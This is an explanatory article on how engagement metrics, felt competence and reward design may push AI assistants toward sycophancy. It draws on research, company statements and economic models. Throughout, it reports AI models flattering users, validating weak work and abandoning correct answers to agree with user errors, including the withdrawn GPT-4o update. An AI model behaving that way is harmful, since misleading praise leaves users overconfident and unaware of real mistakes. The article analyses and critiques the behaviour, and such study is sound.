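# Engagement, the feeling of competence and the design of AI products

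## What engagement and the feeling of competence are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and computer code, and give advice in conversation. The companies that make them earn more when people use them often, and people tend to go back to products that make them feel capable. An assistant can make someone feel capable by helping them do a task well, but also by praising poor work or producing a polished document whose mistakes they never notice. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how far commercial incentives push assistants towards flattery and polish, and in this debate they use terms from product management, machine learning and psychology.

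### How companies measure use

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it in visits, messages or minutes. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period, such as a day or a month. Daily active users are the people who use a product on a given day, each counted once. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what the groups do.

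Suppose 10,000 people sign up for a new assistant on 1 March, and the company randomly gives half of them version A and half version B, which is identical except that every reply opens with a compliment on the question. On 31 March, 1,000 of the version A users and 1,100 of the version B users open the app. Thirty-day retention is therefore 20% for A and 22% for B, and these sign-ups account for 2,100 of the app's daily active users that day. If the compliments made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in seventy, so the company has fair reason to think the compliments brought people back.

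Now suppose the returning users of version A sent 6,000 messages that day, or six each, and those of version B sent 5,500, or five each. Version B has higher retention but fewer messages per active user, so a manager's choice between them will depend on which figure the manager watches. Neither figure explains why a hundred more people returned to version B. Perhaps the compliments encouraged nervous beginners to keep asking until they got a useful answer, or people may simply have enjoyed the compliments.

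OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) separates the two measures. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks a return shows that ChatGPT was useful. That inference is shaky because users would also return to version B.

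### Reward signals and sycophancy

A chat model begins as a general text predictor, and its maker then trains it to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI combines several, with different weights, to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. A bad mix of signals made the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flatter people, so OpenAI withdrew it within days.

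User preferences can thus influence a model at two points. During training, a reward signal can alter the model. Later, A/B tests can help the company decide whether to release a finished candidate. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts support. Researchers would mostly accept something like this definition, but they differ on what it covers. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers only beliefs. It says that a sycophantic model favors answers that match the user's beliefs over true ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define sycophancy as excessive agreement or flattery, which includes praise.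 Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, add the uncritical validation of feelings. On their account, a sycophantic answer can be factually accurate, which distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, or output with no basis in reality.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test for sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must first signal a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the model must then shift towards it, and the shift must make the answer worse, for instance by leaving a false premise uncorrected. Warmth alone does not qualify, nor does agreeing with someone who is right.

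*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts reliably recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they disagreed about softened feedback and deference conveyed through tone. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also give conflicting results. SycEval, which checks whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model in its sample, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. A company's claim to have reduced sycophancy is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

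The review also found a gap in the research relevant to felt competence. Forty-four of the 70 papers studied models that abandon a correct answer to match a user's error, while only twelve studied open praise of the user's abilities or work. A single paper studied models that imply the user is competent by lowering their standards or adjusting their feedback. Findings about models abandoning correct answers may not apply to praise, since Ye and colleagues report that other researchers have found that agreement and praise are separable inside models and that one can turn either up or down without the other.

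*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the studies it reviewed, none of which measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Experiments also sometimes drop the "beyond the facts" part of the definition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a neutral assistant with one that affirms the participant's views and reasoning whether or not they deserve it, so its results concern affirmation in general. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, whereas a language model has no interests to advance. That is a fair point about the English word, but the definition above doesn't require a motive.

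### Felt and actual competence

Felt competence is how capable a person believes they are, or how well they believe they did. Actual competence is how well they did by an outside measure, such as an exam mark. The confidence gap is felt competence minus actual competence on the same task. Experimenters have measured this gap in people who work with AI.

A hypothetical student answers 20 questions with an AI assistant's help. She thinks she got 17 right but got 15. The next day she takes a similar test alone, expects 16 and gets 11, so her overestimate grows from two marks to five. Both scores measure actual competence, so any claim about the gap between felt and actual competence has to state whether the person was using AI. The assistant raised her score by four marks, but she included most of them in her estimate of what she could do without it.

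A rise in felt competence is not a problem in itself. If her confidence and her marks had risen together, the gap between them would not have changed. The gap can also be negative, when people do better than they think.

### Why feeling capable brings people back

The main psychological account comes from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, hold that people have three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting of one's own will) and relatedness (connection with others). On this theory, people will tend to pursue the activities and relationships that satisfy these needs. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, describe competence as a feeling of mastery, a sense that one can succeed and grow. They think people get it most readily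 from challenges of the right difficulty, positive feedback and opportunities to improve.

Deci and Ryan cite experiments from the early 1970s onward in which positive feedback made people more inclined to do a task for its own sake and negative feedback made them less so. In 1984 Vallerand and Reid found that feedback affected motivation by changing how competent people felt. In other experiments, praise increased motivation only when people felt responsible for the good performance.

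The experimenters varied the feedback and found that it was linked to motivation through people's perception of their own competence. This suggests that feeling competent can be enough to make people want to continue, at least over a short session. It doesn't show that empty praise is good for them. Deci and Ryan treat the needs as conditions for growth and health, and they warn that people whose needs go unmet may turn to substitutes that leave those needs even less satisfied.

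Video games are a good place to look for the same effect because hardly anyone has to play them. In the first of four studies in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006), 89 students played Super Mario 64 for twenty minutes and rated statements such as "I felt very capable and effective". They could then carry on with Mario or switch to another popular game, which they knew only from a product description. Thirty-one carried on and 54 switched. Students who felt more competent were more likely to carry on (standardised coefficient 0.41, where zero means no relation), but a feeling of autonomy did not predict the choice (−0.04).

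Another of the studies had 58 students try up to four games on separate days. After controlling for autonomy, students who felt more competent across all the games were no more eager to play again than other students. But each student tended to prefer the games that had made them feel competent. This second comparison, between games for the same student, is the relevant one for a company choosing between two versions of a product.

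These results warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers measured felt competence rather than assigning it, so liking Mario from the first minute might have made a student both feel capable and keep playing. They also didn't compare the feeling with any record of how well students played, so the studies cannot separate good players from players who only felt they were good. The link was also weaker among regular players. Ryan and colleagues surveyed 730 members of an online gaming community and found that felt competence predicted how many more months members planned to play, but the coefficient was only 0.14. Autonomy and relatedness mattered about as much, and the whole model explained roughly a tenth of the variation. Przybylski, Rigby and Ryan (2010) later based a general account of the appeal of games on the same needs in *A Motivational Model of Video Game Engagement*. Feeling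 competent seems to be one of several things that draw people to games.

Product designers reached a similar idea in a different way. In *Badass*, Kathy Sierra (2015) tells companies to make their users good at something, because skilled users are good for business. In her example, a man asks a photographer friend how he blurred the background of a picture. The man then learns about aperture from Canon's website and decides he needs a new camera and lens. In a blurb for the book, the business writer Daniel Pink summarized the idea by saying that many people do not care how awesome a product is, only how awesome they are when they use it.

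Pink's version would fit a flattering chatbot quite well, but Sierra's own would not. She warns against what she calls "faux-badass" and asks companies to check whether users have become more skilled and knowledgeable, not whether they feel that they have. This is a design writer's advice rather than an experimental finding, but the dispute over AI assistants is about the same distinction.

### Four routes to felt competence

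An AI product can make users feel more competent through better results, less effort, praise or agreement, and credit for work the AI did.

In the simplest case, people feel more competent because their results improve. A café owner whose accounts never add up asks an AI assistant for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it in, and the totals match the till. She feels more capable, and she is while she has the assistant. Whether she could write the next formula alone depends on whether she read the assistant's explanation. Sierra counts growing skill as a reward in addition to the results it brings, and an owner who skipped the explanation gets only the results.

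Less effort can make people feel more competent without improving their work. A tenant who gets a letter of complaint to his landlord in two minutes instead of forty may come away feeling that he is good at letters, even though the letter is no better than the one he would have written. The Mario players who found the controls intuitive also felt more competent, and their feelings of competence and autonomy accounted for most of the link between easy controls and wanting to play again. But when Ryan and colleagues had students play a highly rated Zelda game and a poorly rated one based on the film *A Bug's Life*, the students found the controls about equally easy, and ease was associated with wanting to play more only in Zelda.

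Praise or agreement can make people feel more competent without any change in their work. When a student pastes in a weak essay and the assistant calls it insightful, she feels like a better writer. Such praise is sycophantic to the extent that the essay doesn't deserve it. Accurate praise, by contrast, tells her something true that she can use.

People can also feel competent by taking credit for an AI's work. Suppose an office worker has an assistant write a presentation, changes a few words and accepts his colleagues' compliments. By the next quarter he thinks he is good at presentations. He can produce better ones with the AI, but his own ability has not improved. In the feedback experiments, praise motivated people only when they felt responsible for the performance. If this also holds for work done with AI, which those experiments could not test, a compliment will motivate users more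 when the assistant leaves them feeling like the author than when its contribution is obvious.

A single exchange can involve all four. In five minutes, a job applicant gets a stronger cover letter than he could have written himself, along with a compliment on his background, and he signs the letter as his own. If he comes back the next day, retention rises by the same amount whichever of the four brought him back.

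## The case that AI companies profit from flattering their users

Critics of the AI industry point out that retention figures look the same whether users came back for help or for praise. They argue that flattery brings people back and so improves the usual measures of success, and that companies will therefore supply more of it than is good for users.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Cheng and colleagues, in a paper published in *Science* in March 2026. They write that sycophancy creates "perverse incentives" because "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." In their experiments, people who got a flattering answer about a personal conflict said they were more likely to use the assistant again. In an earlier draft, Cheng and colleagues describe how the problem could reinforce itself. People trust a flattering assistant more,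 so they consult it more. Their approval then goes into training, because developers tune models to please users in the moment. A developer who notices the result has little reason to correct it, since flattery increases engagement. In the published version, they add that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release.

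The experiments support the first part of this argument better than the rest. Participants said they intended to return, but the researchers did not check whether they did. The claims about developers are inferences from users' preferences, since the experiments did not examine how any company makes decisions.

Other critics put more weight on intent. In his April 2026 blog post *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier attributes chatbots' flattery to "corporate for-profit decisions" rather than to the technology itself. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us* (Huffington, 2026), compares sycophancy to a "dark pattern", an interface that tricks people, such as a hidden unsubscribe link. He calls it a strategy for producing addictive behaviour. On Cheng and colleagues' account, a company could drift into flattery by following its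 ratings, without anyone there intending to. An internal memo asking for more flattery would therefore support Schneier and Keane, but its absence would do little to weaken Cheng's argument.

Zoë Hitzig is the closest this case has to an inside witness. She spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and resigned in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements. In a *New York Times* essay that DT Next republished, she wrote that the company was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She added that OpenAI reportedly already optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. Both hedges are hers, and she doesn't say that she saw this happen, so on flattery her essay is informed opinion about incentives rather than testimony.

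Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, expects AI companies to keep personalising their products, both to make them more useful and to lock users in. She wrote this in her introduction to *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay by Miranda Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. Bogen points out that language models all work in much the same way, so customers can easily leave when a competitor releases a better one. Companies also have to raise large sums for computing power, which adds to the pressure to keep customers. Bogen worries mainly about what companies will do with personal data, but an assistant that remembers what someone is proud of could also flatter them more precisely.

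Some people in the industry think users won't tolerate much candour. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Mikhail Parakhin, who once led Microsoft's Bing, said people are "ridiculously sensitive" to fully honest opinions and hear them as insults. He concluded that developers need to train models to be somewhat sycophantic.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update seems to be a counterexample, because users had complained about its flattery. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued on his blog that people familiar with AI objected because the model flattered them clumsily, and that the incentives to flatter remained. If he is right, companies have a reason to flatter more skilfully. But his explanation fits almost any reaction, since complaints can be attributed to clumsy flattery and a lack of complaints to flattery that worked. Testing it requires a way to measure flattery that doesn't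 rely on users to report it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. That counts against the idea that companies are steadily competing to flatter users more, but it doesn't show that the current level is harmless or how it came about. The ordinary chatbot in their main experiment, which was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

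### What has to be true

The argument depends first on timing, because a user feels the effect of a compliment at once, while a bad clause in a contract may cause trouble a year later, or never. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, told Fortune (2025) that a sycophantic chatbot was like "a digital yes-man available 24/7", and that people might make serious decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good. Users can protect themselves better on some tasks than on others. The café owner with the spreadsheet can compare her totals with the till. Someone who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother has no such record to check against, and may not realise that the answer needs checking. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

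The case also requires that companies act on measures that favour flattery. Ratings arrive within seconds and return visits within weeks, so both can easily miss a mistake that surfaces later. OpenAI also rewards correct answers in training, so for the case to hold, the measures that reward pleasing people must outweigh those that reward being right.

Finally, the argument requires that companies lose users when they flatter them less than their rivals do. Suppose one company makes its assistant more candid and a rival does not. If users can switch in a minute, and the first thing they notice about the candid assistant is its criticism, some will leave before they learn how useful that criticism was. But users can just as easily leave a flattering assistant that has let them down. They leave over faults they can see, so this premise depends heavily on the first.

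### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied similar markets since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. In his model, sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars withdraw. By analogy, a company that spends money on making its assistant more accurate will struggle to recover the cost if customers can't see the difference.

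*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the idea to AI with an experiment that simulates a market in which some systems are good and others are lemons. The experiment varies how much buyers learn about quality in advance. Buyers find out how good a system was after using it, but the market is so large that they can't use this to judge the next one. People who use the same assistant every day can judge it better, provided that they notice when it fails.

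Users often never find out whether an answer was good, and such answers are better modelled as credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Medical, legal and financial advice are standard cases, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes how generative AI is entering the markets for all three. An assistant's answers vary in how easily users can judge them. Users can tell that code is faulty when it crashes, while feedback on a business plan is close to a pure credence good. On this theory, flattery should be most profitable where users take longest to learn whether an answer was right.

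Neither model quite fits flattery, because both assume only that the buyer lacks information. Praise also misleads the user by making the product seem better.

### What people choose and what they want

A second body of theory concerns what a company learns from watching its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host thinks the guest must want more and refills it. The guest finishes that one too and goes home wishing he had eaten less. The host meant well, but he inferred what the guest wanted from what the guest did, when the guest's choices in the moment conflicted with his own considered view.

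Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. They think that even a platform that aimed to make its users happy would go wrong if it relied on their behaviour to find out what does so. The problem would then go deeper than the usual explanation, which is that platforms don't have that aim. For AI assistants, this supports the version of the argument in which no one intends to exploit users. An engineer who sincerely wants to help could see that users prefer the more complimentary of two replies and conclude that users want compliments.

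Under the theory, the incentive also has a limit. According to a press release on Newswise about the paper, regretful users may quit a platform altogether, so a platform that encouraged less scrolling might get less of each user's time but keep more users. A company that wants to keep users for years therefore has a selfish reason for restraint. Flattery may escape this limit, though, because a user whose weak essay got high praise may never find out and so, unlike the guest who knows he ate too many chips, has nothing to regret.

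### News that agrees with its readers

Newspapers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Economists have offered two explanations for why papers slant the news towards what readers already believe.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, in *The Market for News* (2005), assume that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. In their model, newspapers slant their stories to suit, and competition lowers prices but doesn't remove the slant. Where readers disagree with one another, rival newspapers divide the readers between them, and each slants towards its own readers' beliefs. An AI assistant can take this further than any newspaper because it can tailor its answers to each user.

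*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents a model in which news outlets slant their reports toward readers' existing beliefs, even though the readers want only the truth. These readers don't know which sources are reliable, so they judge a source partly by whether it fits what they already think. An invented example shows why that is reasonable. A woman is 80% sure that her business plan is sound. She consults an adviser who, as far as she knows, is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who tosses a coin. An expert would approve the plan with probability 0.8 and a fraud with probability 0.5. If the adviser approves, the chance that he is an expert rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If he objects, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. An adviser who wants to keep her business therefore does better by agreeing, even though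 she isn't vain and has reasoned correctly.

The two theories differ on what would reduce slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth later, because a source that wrongly told them what they expected then loses credibility. If the woman's plan fails, she knows that the adviser who approved it was no expert. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers pay for the confirmation itself, so learning that the paper is slanted won't necessarily put them off.

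Some users seem to mistake agreement for quality, like the participants who called flattering models objective. Others seem to want affirmation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who deliberately sought affirming answers. Better information about accuracy would help them less than it would help users who mistake agreement for quality.

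### When flattery pays

In an invented example of how the premises fit together, a user makes 20 mistakes in 100 tasks. A candid version of an assistant catches 16 of them and misses 4, while a flattering version catches 8 and misses 12. Flattery adds 2 percentage points to retention, but each missed mistake that the user later notices subtracts 1 point.

The flattering version misses 8 more mistakes than the candid one. If users notice a share *s* of the missed mistakes, the company's net gain from flattery is 2 − 8*s* points. The company therefore gains from flattery only if users notice fewer than a quarter of the missed mistakes.

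| Share of uncaught mistakes noticed | Effect on retention, candid version | Effect on retention, flattering version | Net gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.4 points | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| 25% | −1.0 points | −1.0 points | 0 |
| 50% | −2.0 points | −4.0 points | −2.0 points |

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models the opposite extreme, a market where a user who receives a made-up answer always sees that it was wrong and leaves for good. Sellers have a reason to take care because each failure loses them a customer and that customer's income. If every user in the invented example noticed every mistake, flattery would lose 6 points even if each mistake subtracted only 1 point.

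The effect of mistakes depends on when users notice them, as well as whether they do. Suppose that users eventually notice half of the uncaught mistakes, but only a tenth within the thirty days of an A/B test. The test shows the flattering version ahead by 1.2 points, so the company releases it. Once users have noticed the full half, that version is 2 points behind. A company that trusts its test can therefore choose flattery even when it is unprofitable.

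Other changes to the figures make flattery safer for the company. If an assistant's memory of past conversations makes leaving a nuisance, as Bogen expects, a noticed mistake might subtract half a point instead of one. Flattery would then benefit the company until users noticed half of the uncaught mistakes. Or suppose the flattering version catches 14 mistakes, only two fewer than the candid one. The net gain is then 2 − 2*s*, which is positive unless users notice every uncaught mistake. The most durable flattery is therefore the kind that harms the work least, such as warm praise added to competent corrections. Such praise could still lead users to overestimate their ability.

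The example understates the case for candour because it ignores any retention the candid version gains by catching mistakes. Users see those corrections, and some will be grateful for them. If each of the 8 extra catches added a quarter of a point to retention, flattery's 2-point advantage would disappear, even if users never noticed an uncaught mistake.

### Which premises need evidence

The share of mistakes that people notice matters most here and is probably the hardest number to find. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users had detected the model's flattery by feeding it bad business ideas, comparing its answers with those of other models, or asking the same question in different ways. But users who hadn't noticed any flattery had no reason to post about it, so the study can't be used to estimate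 how many of them there were. Spotting flattery also differs from spotting a mistake. A user can recognize "Fantastic question!" as flattery and still miss the error in the third paragraph.

It is also unclear how much a company loses when a user notices a mistake, partly because the mistakes in the example are the user's own. A man who finds a wrong date in a cover letter he wrote may blame himself and think no worse of the assistant that overlooked it. He would probably be less forgiving of an error the assistant had introduced.

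The 2-point gain needs evidence of actual returns, and it may depend on how much flattery a product already contains. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level beyond which more validation puts people off. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that disapproved of the user's actions. People could easily prefer support to disapproval without wanting more support than they already get. A company whose product is at the bliss point would gain nothing by adding flattery but could still lose users by reducing it.

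## The case that people return because the product helps them

OpenAI's executives have made the fullest public defence of the industry. They agree with critics that incentives shape products, but say their own incentives favour helping users. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul".

### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

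OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, told them that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and repeated the company's view that return visits are a sign of usefulness.

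When OpenAI published the August 2025 statement, ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would soon stop giving a direct answer to questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and would help the user think the decision through. A flatterer would want to keep the user talking and to give a gratifying verdict, so both changes give something up, though the break reminder doesn't give up much because one of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting". In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI pledged not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

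The pledge about time spent doesn't address most of the critics' argument, which is about return visits. An assistant that flattered every user for five minutes a day would comply with the pledge and could still have excellent retention.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Alex Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* (August 2025) that OpenAI has no particular reason to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, because the product is free and people who like it subscribe. He contrasted this with social media, where he thinks the business pushes companies away from the right thing. He made the same case in Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* (2025), quoting a line he credits to the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." OpenAI has since begun to sell advertising, which by Munger's reasoning is a second incentive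 to consider.

The early history of ChatGPT partly supports Turley. When OpenAI released it in late 2022, it was close to a throwaway prototype, and the team expected to wind it down after learning from the first data. But people kept coming back. OpenAI didn't hire an audience measurement company to track how often they returned until early 2023, and Turley recalls colleagues asking why it would matter. It is therefore very unlikely that the first users came back because a product team was tuning for retention. Flattery may still have played a part, because OpenAI had already trained the model using human ratings.

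Turley attributes the later growth in roughly equal parts to better models, new capabilities such as search, and ordinary product work such as letting people use ChatGPT without an account. But he counts personality among the model improvements, so his breakdown can't separate usefulness from charm. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. The broader range is better evidence of usefulness than the frequency. Someone who got sound advice about a boiler has a reason to ask for help with a tax form, although someone who enjoys compliments could also seek them on many subjects.

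### Confidence that matches ability

Fidji Simo wrote the most ambitious version of the defence, *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025), shortly before she joined OpenAI as its chief executive of applications. She argues that AI can give ordinary people what the rich already buy, such as expert knowledge, coaching and free time. When she had a complex chronic illness, her specialists didn't talk to one another, so she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics. Few patients could do that, but an AI assistant can explain a lab result to any patient. A patient who understands her results both feels and is more in charge of her care.

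Simo's other example is her nine-year-old daughter, who used AI tools to build a working website for a children's party-planning business in one weekend. By any outside measure, the girl could do something new. But her parents had to step in before she ordered confetti cannons, so her judgement hadn't grown as fast as her technical ability.

The essay is most persuasive on self-doubt, which Simo ranks with isolation and burnout among the biggest barriers many people face. OpenAI's August 2025 statement similarly describes ChatGPT offering a "tailored pep talk" before a hard conversation with a boss. A nurse who would score 80% in an exam for a senior post might expect only 60%, a confidence gap of −20 points, and so not sit it. If encouragement raises her estimate to 75%, the estimate becomes more accurate and she takes the exam. She would lose that benefit if the assistant withheld all praise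 for fear of sycophancy.

If the assistant gives the same pep talk to a colleague who also expects 60% but would score 50%, the gap between his expected and actual scores widens from 10 points to 25. The assistant can help the nurse without misleading her colleague only if it can tell how good each of them is, which means looking at their work and reporting honestly on it.

Simo mixes up actual and felt competence in her figures. Her claim that people learn twice as much from AI tutors as from human ones is about actual competence. She also cites a 2024 OpenAI study in which 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them understand complex ideas more easily. This is evidence of felt competence, since people who had read a smooth explanation and absorbed little of it might well have agreed.

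### Adults who want a warm assistant

The argument from autonomy is that adults may decide for themselves what sort of assistant they want, including an affectionate one. OpenAI's staff were already divided over this in 2020, when an app called Replika used the company's model to let people create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought supplying Replika was too risky, while some colleagues said adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is closer to the view of those colleagues. In it, OpenAI's chief executive promises users as much latitude as the company can reasonably allow, with more caution where the harms are uncertain.

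Users have made this case more forcefully than any executive. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to the older model. Platformer judged the new model clearly better at coding and creative writing, but called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Turley told Heath that overall usage was still growing, so by his account OpenAI didn't bring the model back to reverse a decline. He also said that users calling ChatGPT their only and best friend is a side effect, not something he set out to build.

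*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described practical dependence, such as on a carefully tuned way of working. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. Many people objected to losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found a similar mixture of reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Trust and continuity of the relationship made up about 23% of the reasons users gave, and users' rights about 18%.

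When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, TechRadar reported. Fortune (2026) estimated that this meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would mean several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, and fewer than one in ten users paid in August 2025. Among people who could choose GPT-4o, perhaps 1% or more did so each day.

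The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. People have mourned other models too. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes users calling that model's retirement "painful", and the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) defends an old voice feature partly on professional and accessibility grounds. Some of the anger over GPT-4o was probably about losing a familiar tool, regardless of its conversational style.

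These protests support the autonomy argument but are harder to reconcile with the claim that people return because the product helps them. According to Platformer, OpenAI had shipped a more capable model, and its most vocal customers wanted the old one back, more often out of attachment than for practical reasons.

A critic can also reply that the product created the preference. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That is a reason for caution, but people become attached to many products, and this isn't usually thought to cancel their right to choose. What users know about the product seems to matter more. Someone who picks "friendly" from ChatGPT's list of personalities knows what she is getting, so autonomy is a good defence of the tone, and warmth alone isn't sycophancy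 on the definition that Li and colleagues use. But a man whose assistant praises his business plan and leaves out its fatal flaw never agreed to that omission, so autonomy is a poor defence of it.

### Work in which mistakes surface

In coding and other paid work, mistakes often surface quickly, and customers who notice them can switch to a competitor. A company whose product sacrifices accuracy to flatter users should therefore lose the customers who pay the most. In terms of the earlier numerical example, these users notice enough of the missed mistakes that flattery no longer benefits the company.

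OpenAI has a commercial reason to make ChatGPT accurate, because errors can discourage use and the company wants people to be able to use it for medical and legal advice. Heath told Turley that, as a journalist, he didn't use ChatGPT more because it made up facts, which by his reading of OpenAI's documentation could happen in about one GPT-5 response in ten. Turley answered that he wanted to make the product reliable enough for medical and legal advice, because those are the uses where reliability matters. On Lenny's Podcast, he said OpenAI would feel "immense regret" if it had an excellent model for health questions and didn't use it to help people.

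OpenAI's data suggest that this discipline covers a minority of what consumers ask. Work accounts for 32.2% of their requests, down from 51.6% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Coding help makes up only 4.6% of requests, and practical advice 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Even at work, Americans most often use ChatGPT for help with decisions, and a bad decision is harder to spot than a crash. The data leave out business accounts and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, where the discipline should be strongest.

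Defenders could reply that programmers and lonely teenagers often use the same underlying model, so the accuracy programmers demand will benefit everyone. This is plausible for facts but less so for flattery, because OpenAI has a separate team for personality and tone, and could in principle make a model that is strict about users' code but flatters their poetry.

### Sycophancy as a fault of measurement

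Another explanation is that engineers mean well but train the model on what people like because they can't measure helpfulness directly. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone wants to exploit users, and it doesn't require much faith in the market. *Sycophancy*, a set of online notes on interviews with people in the AI industry, contrasts it with Turley's argument about business models and reports that some researchers attribute the whole problem to how the reward is designed.

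Training could make a model flatter its users even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose each reply's score is its accuracy plus *w* times its popularity, where *w* is a weight the engineers choose. A candid reply gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for popularity, and a flattering reply gets 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher when 0.7 + 0.9*w* is greater than 0.9 + 0.5*w*, which happens when *w* is above 0.5. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.4 to 0.6, hoping to make the model more responsive to its users, therefore makes training favour the flattering reply over the candid one.

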